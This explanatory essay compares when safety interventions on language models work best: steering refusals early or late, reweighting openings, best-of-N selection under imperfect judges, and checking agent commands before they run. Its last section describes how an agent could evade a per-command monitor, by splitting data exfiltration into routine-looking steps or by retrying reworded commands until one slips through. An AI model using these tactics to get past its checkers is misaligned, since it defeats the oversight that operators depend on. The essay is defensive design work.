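He and colleagues then moved this single intervention to later steps. The effect weakened the later they intervened, and it dropped sharply after the first step when they steered only one internal feature. This is partly because the replies were short. Unsteered answers to these problems averaged 17 tokens, and some were only about three tokens long, so a later intervention often had little left to change. The benefit also depended on the task, since steering the same Llama model left its accuracy on graduate-level science questions almost unchanged.

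Steering once may not be enough to make a model refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added a direction associated with detecting harm to a multilingual model. In a single pass, the effect on the refusal token faded within about two layers and had vanished by the output. Adding the direction at every step of generation restored much of the refusal behaviour. This experiment and the one-token intervention for reasoning used different features, models and layers, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that success with reasoning may not carry over to safety.

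Similarly, steering refusals in diffusion language models works best in the early steps of generation, according to *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Steering only in the late steps produces a fraction of the effect.

Late or prolonged steering can also damage the text. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense of verbs in two small models. When asked for a random sentence, the unsteered Llama model described a sunset. Steering it towards the present tense at every step produced the right tense but changed the topic to a 25-year-old vegetarian.

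To study timing, the researchers had the model repeat the sentence "It is snowing." while steering it towards the past. Steering at the token just before the verb gave "It was snowing." Steering at the verb had no effect, because the model had already written "is". Steering throughout generation gave a sentence that began "It was a day". These tests used only a handful of sentences, examined by hand, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. They also suggest that "early" should mean before the token that settles the feature, which isn't always near the start of a reply.

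### Acting early or late

A system that acts on the prompt has the least information. It can refuse a request that looks dangerous, but one prompt can lead to both harmful and harmless replies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods that steer towards refusal only when the model's activations suggest that a request is harmful. Changing how the model processes the prompt can also be less reliable than acting during generation. When Klerings and colleagues intervened during prompt processing, they could change the tense of the output if the model had to repeat a sentence, but not if it had to convert one to another tense.

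Intervening in the first few tokens adds little overhead, and the opening often determines whether the model refuses. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* reports that inserting "Wait, think safely" in the first few steps of a model's reasoning was usually enough to redirect it. A similar phrase that didn't mention safety, "Wait, think again", did not redirect it. But the researchers didn't test a program that could intervene only in later steps, so late intervention might have worked too.

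The effect of a mistaken estimate depends on how the system uses it. Stopping a harmless reply leaves the user without an answer, whereas making one opening less likely usually only changes the wording. Reweighting can also work with rough estimates when the options differ widely in risk. For example, if a system estimates the risk of the complying opening at 0.75 when it is really 0.9, the opening's probability still falls from 1% to 0.25%, compared with 0.1% for the correct estimate.

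Intervening early misses harm that develops later. In the two-openings example, one in a thousand refusals turns harmful after the opening. Once a system has reweighted the first token, these replies account for just over half of the remaining risk. The system has to keep checking to catch them, and when it does, it may have only a few tokens in which to act. Monitoring every token and intervening gently at the opening therefore address different parts of the risk, and a service can do both.

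### Choosing among finished replies

A service can avoid deciding when to intervene during generation by waiting until the reply is complete. It can check a single reply and generate another if the first fails, or it can use best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ replies at once and chooses the one with the best score.

With a perfect judge, best-of-$N$ fails only when all $N$ replies are harmful, which happens with probability $q_0^N$. For a risk of 1%, two replies reduce that to one in 10,000. Real judges miss some harm, and more attempts don't fix this. If a judge accepts every safe reply but also 20% of harmful ones, a service that retries until a reply passes will deliver a harmful one with probability

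$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.01}{0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 0.002$$

That is one-fifth of the original risk, however many attempts the service allows. Choosing the highest-scoring reply can even favour harmful replies that the judge overrates.

For ordinary prompts, retrying takes little extra computation. If each reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe and the judge is perfect, the service generates an average of 1.01 replies per prompt, while best-of-8 always generates eight. With either method, the user sees nothing until the reply is finished and checked. Generating a 600-token reply takes 12 seconds at 50 tokens per second.

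Retrying full replies until one is acceptable can also be inefficient. In Rohatgi and colleagues' three-token example, only one in about 3,300 replies of 20 tokens avoids c, so a system that retries full replies would need about 3,300 attempts on average. A system with access to the value of every prefix would need about 1.5 draws per token, or 30 in total. Guiding each token therefore helps most when acceptable replies are rare but easy to find one token at a time.

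In practice, poor value estimates can outweigh this advantage. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, using two models with three billion parameters. They scored replies by helpfulness minus a penalty for harm, and used sample prompts to set the penalty to keep average harm within a chosen limit. This method gives the intended balance when the system samples complete replies, but is only approximate for token-by-token methods because the exact rule depends on every possible continuation.

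On 1,024 test prompts, safety training gave the best overall balance of helpfulness and safety, and best-of-$N$ gave the best balance among the methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. The token-by-token methods made Llama's replies safer but less helpful than the unguided model's. The best of these methods used a value function trained to predict how unfinished replies would turn out. The weaker ones scored unfinished text with a model trained on complete replies, or assumed that every opening was as good as the reply it came from.

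That ranking depends partly on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini rated the replies, the method with the trained value function did much better, and changing the harm penalty made little difference to best-of-$N$. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating general quality, so they put more weight on the specialised models.

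Selection works poorly under attack, when safe replies may be too rare to find. If an attack makes 99% of replies unsafe, a service must generate 100 replies on average to get a safe one. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* describes a related failure within the reasoning. Researchers sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step and kept the safest, but even that fell below the safety threshold. After they inserted the phrase about thinking safely, as few as two candidates were enough. The model could still reason safely, but the attack had made this so unlikely that the program had to change the probabilities before choosing.

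### Checking an action before it runs

An agent's command does nothing until a program carries it out. A system can therefore wait to check the complete command, which provides more information than a partial one, and still prevent the harm. Martin and colleagues used this kind of check in the Fermat experiment.

The delay is also easier to accept than in a chat. If an agent spends ten seconds writing each command and the check takes half a second, the task takes about 5% longer. A person's approval could take minutes, so it makes sense to require it only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or sending money. For other actions, the system can run the command on a copy of the data and apply the changes only after checking the result.

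The text of a command may not reveal what it does. Whether running "update.py" is harmless or destructive depends on the file's contents, so the checker needs to read the file too. Harm can also be spread over several commands. An agent might copy customer records to a temporary folder, compress them and upload the archive, and each step could look routine to a checker that reads only one command at a time. Reading the whole history helps, but takes more computation as the task gets longer.

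A blocked command also doesn't end the task, since the agent can try another way. False alarms therefore do less harm than in a chat, but an agent with a harmful plan gets more chances to carry it out. If a checker misses 5% of harmful commands, and each rewording has an independent chance of being missed, an agent that tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the checker. The system can reduce this risk by counting blocked attempts and pausing the agent after the first few.
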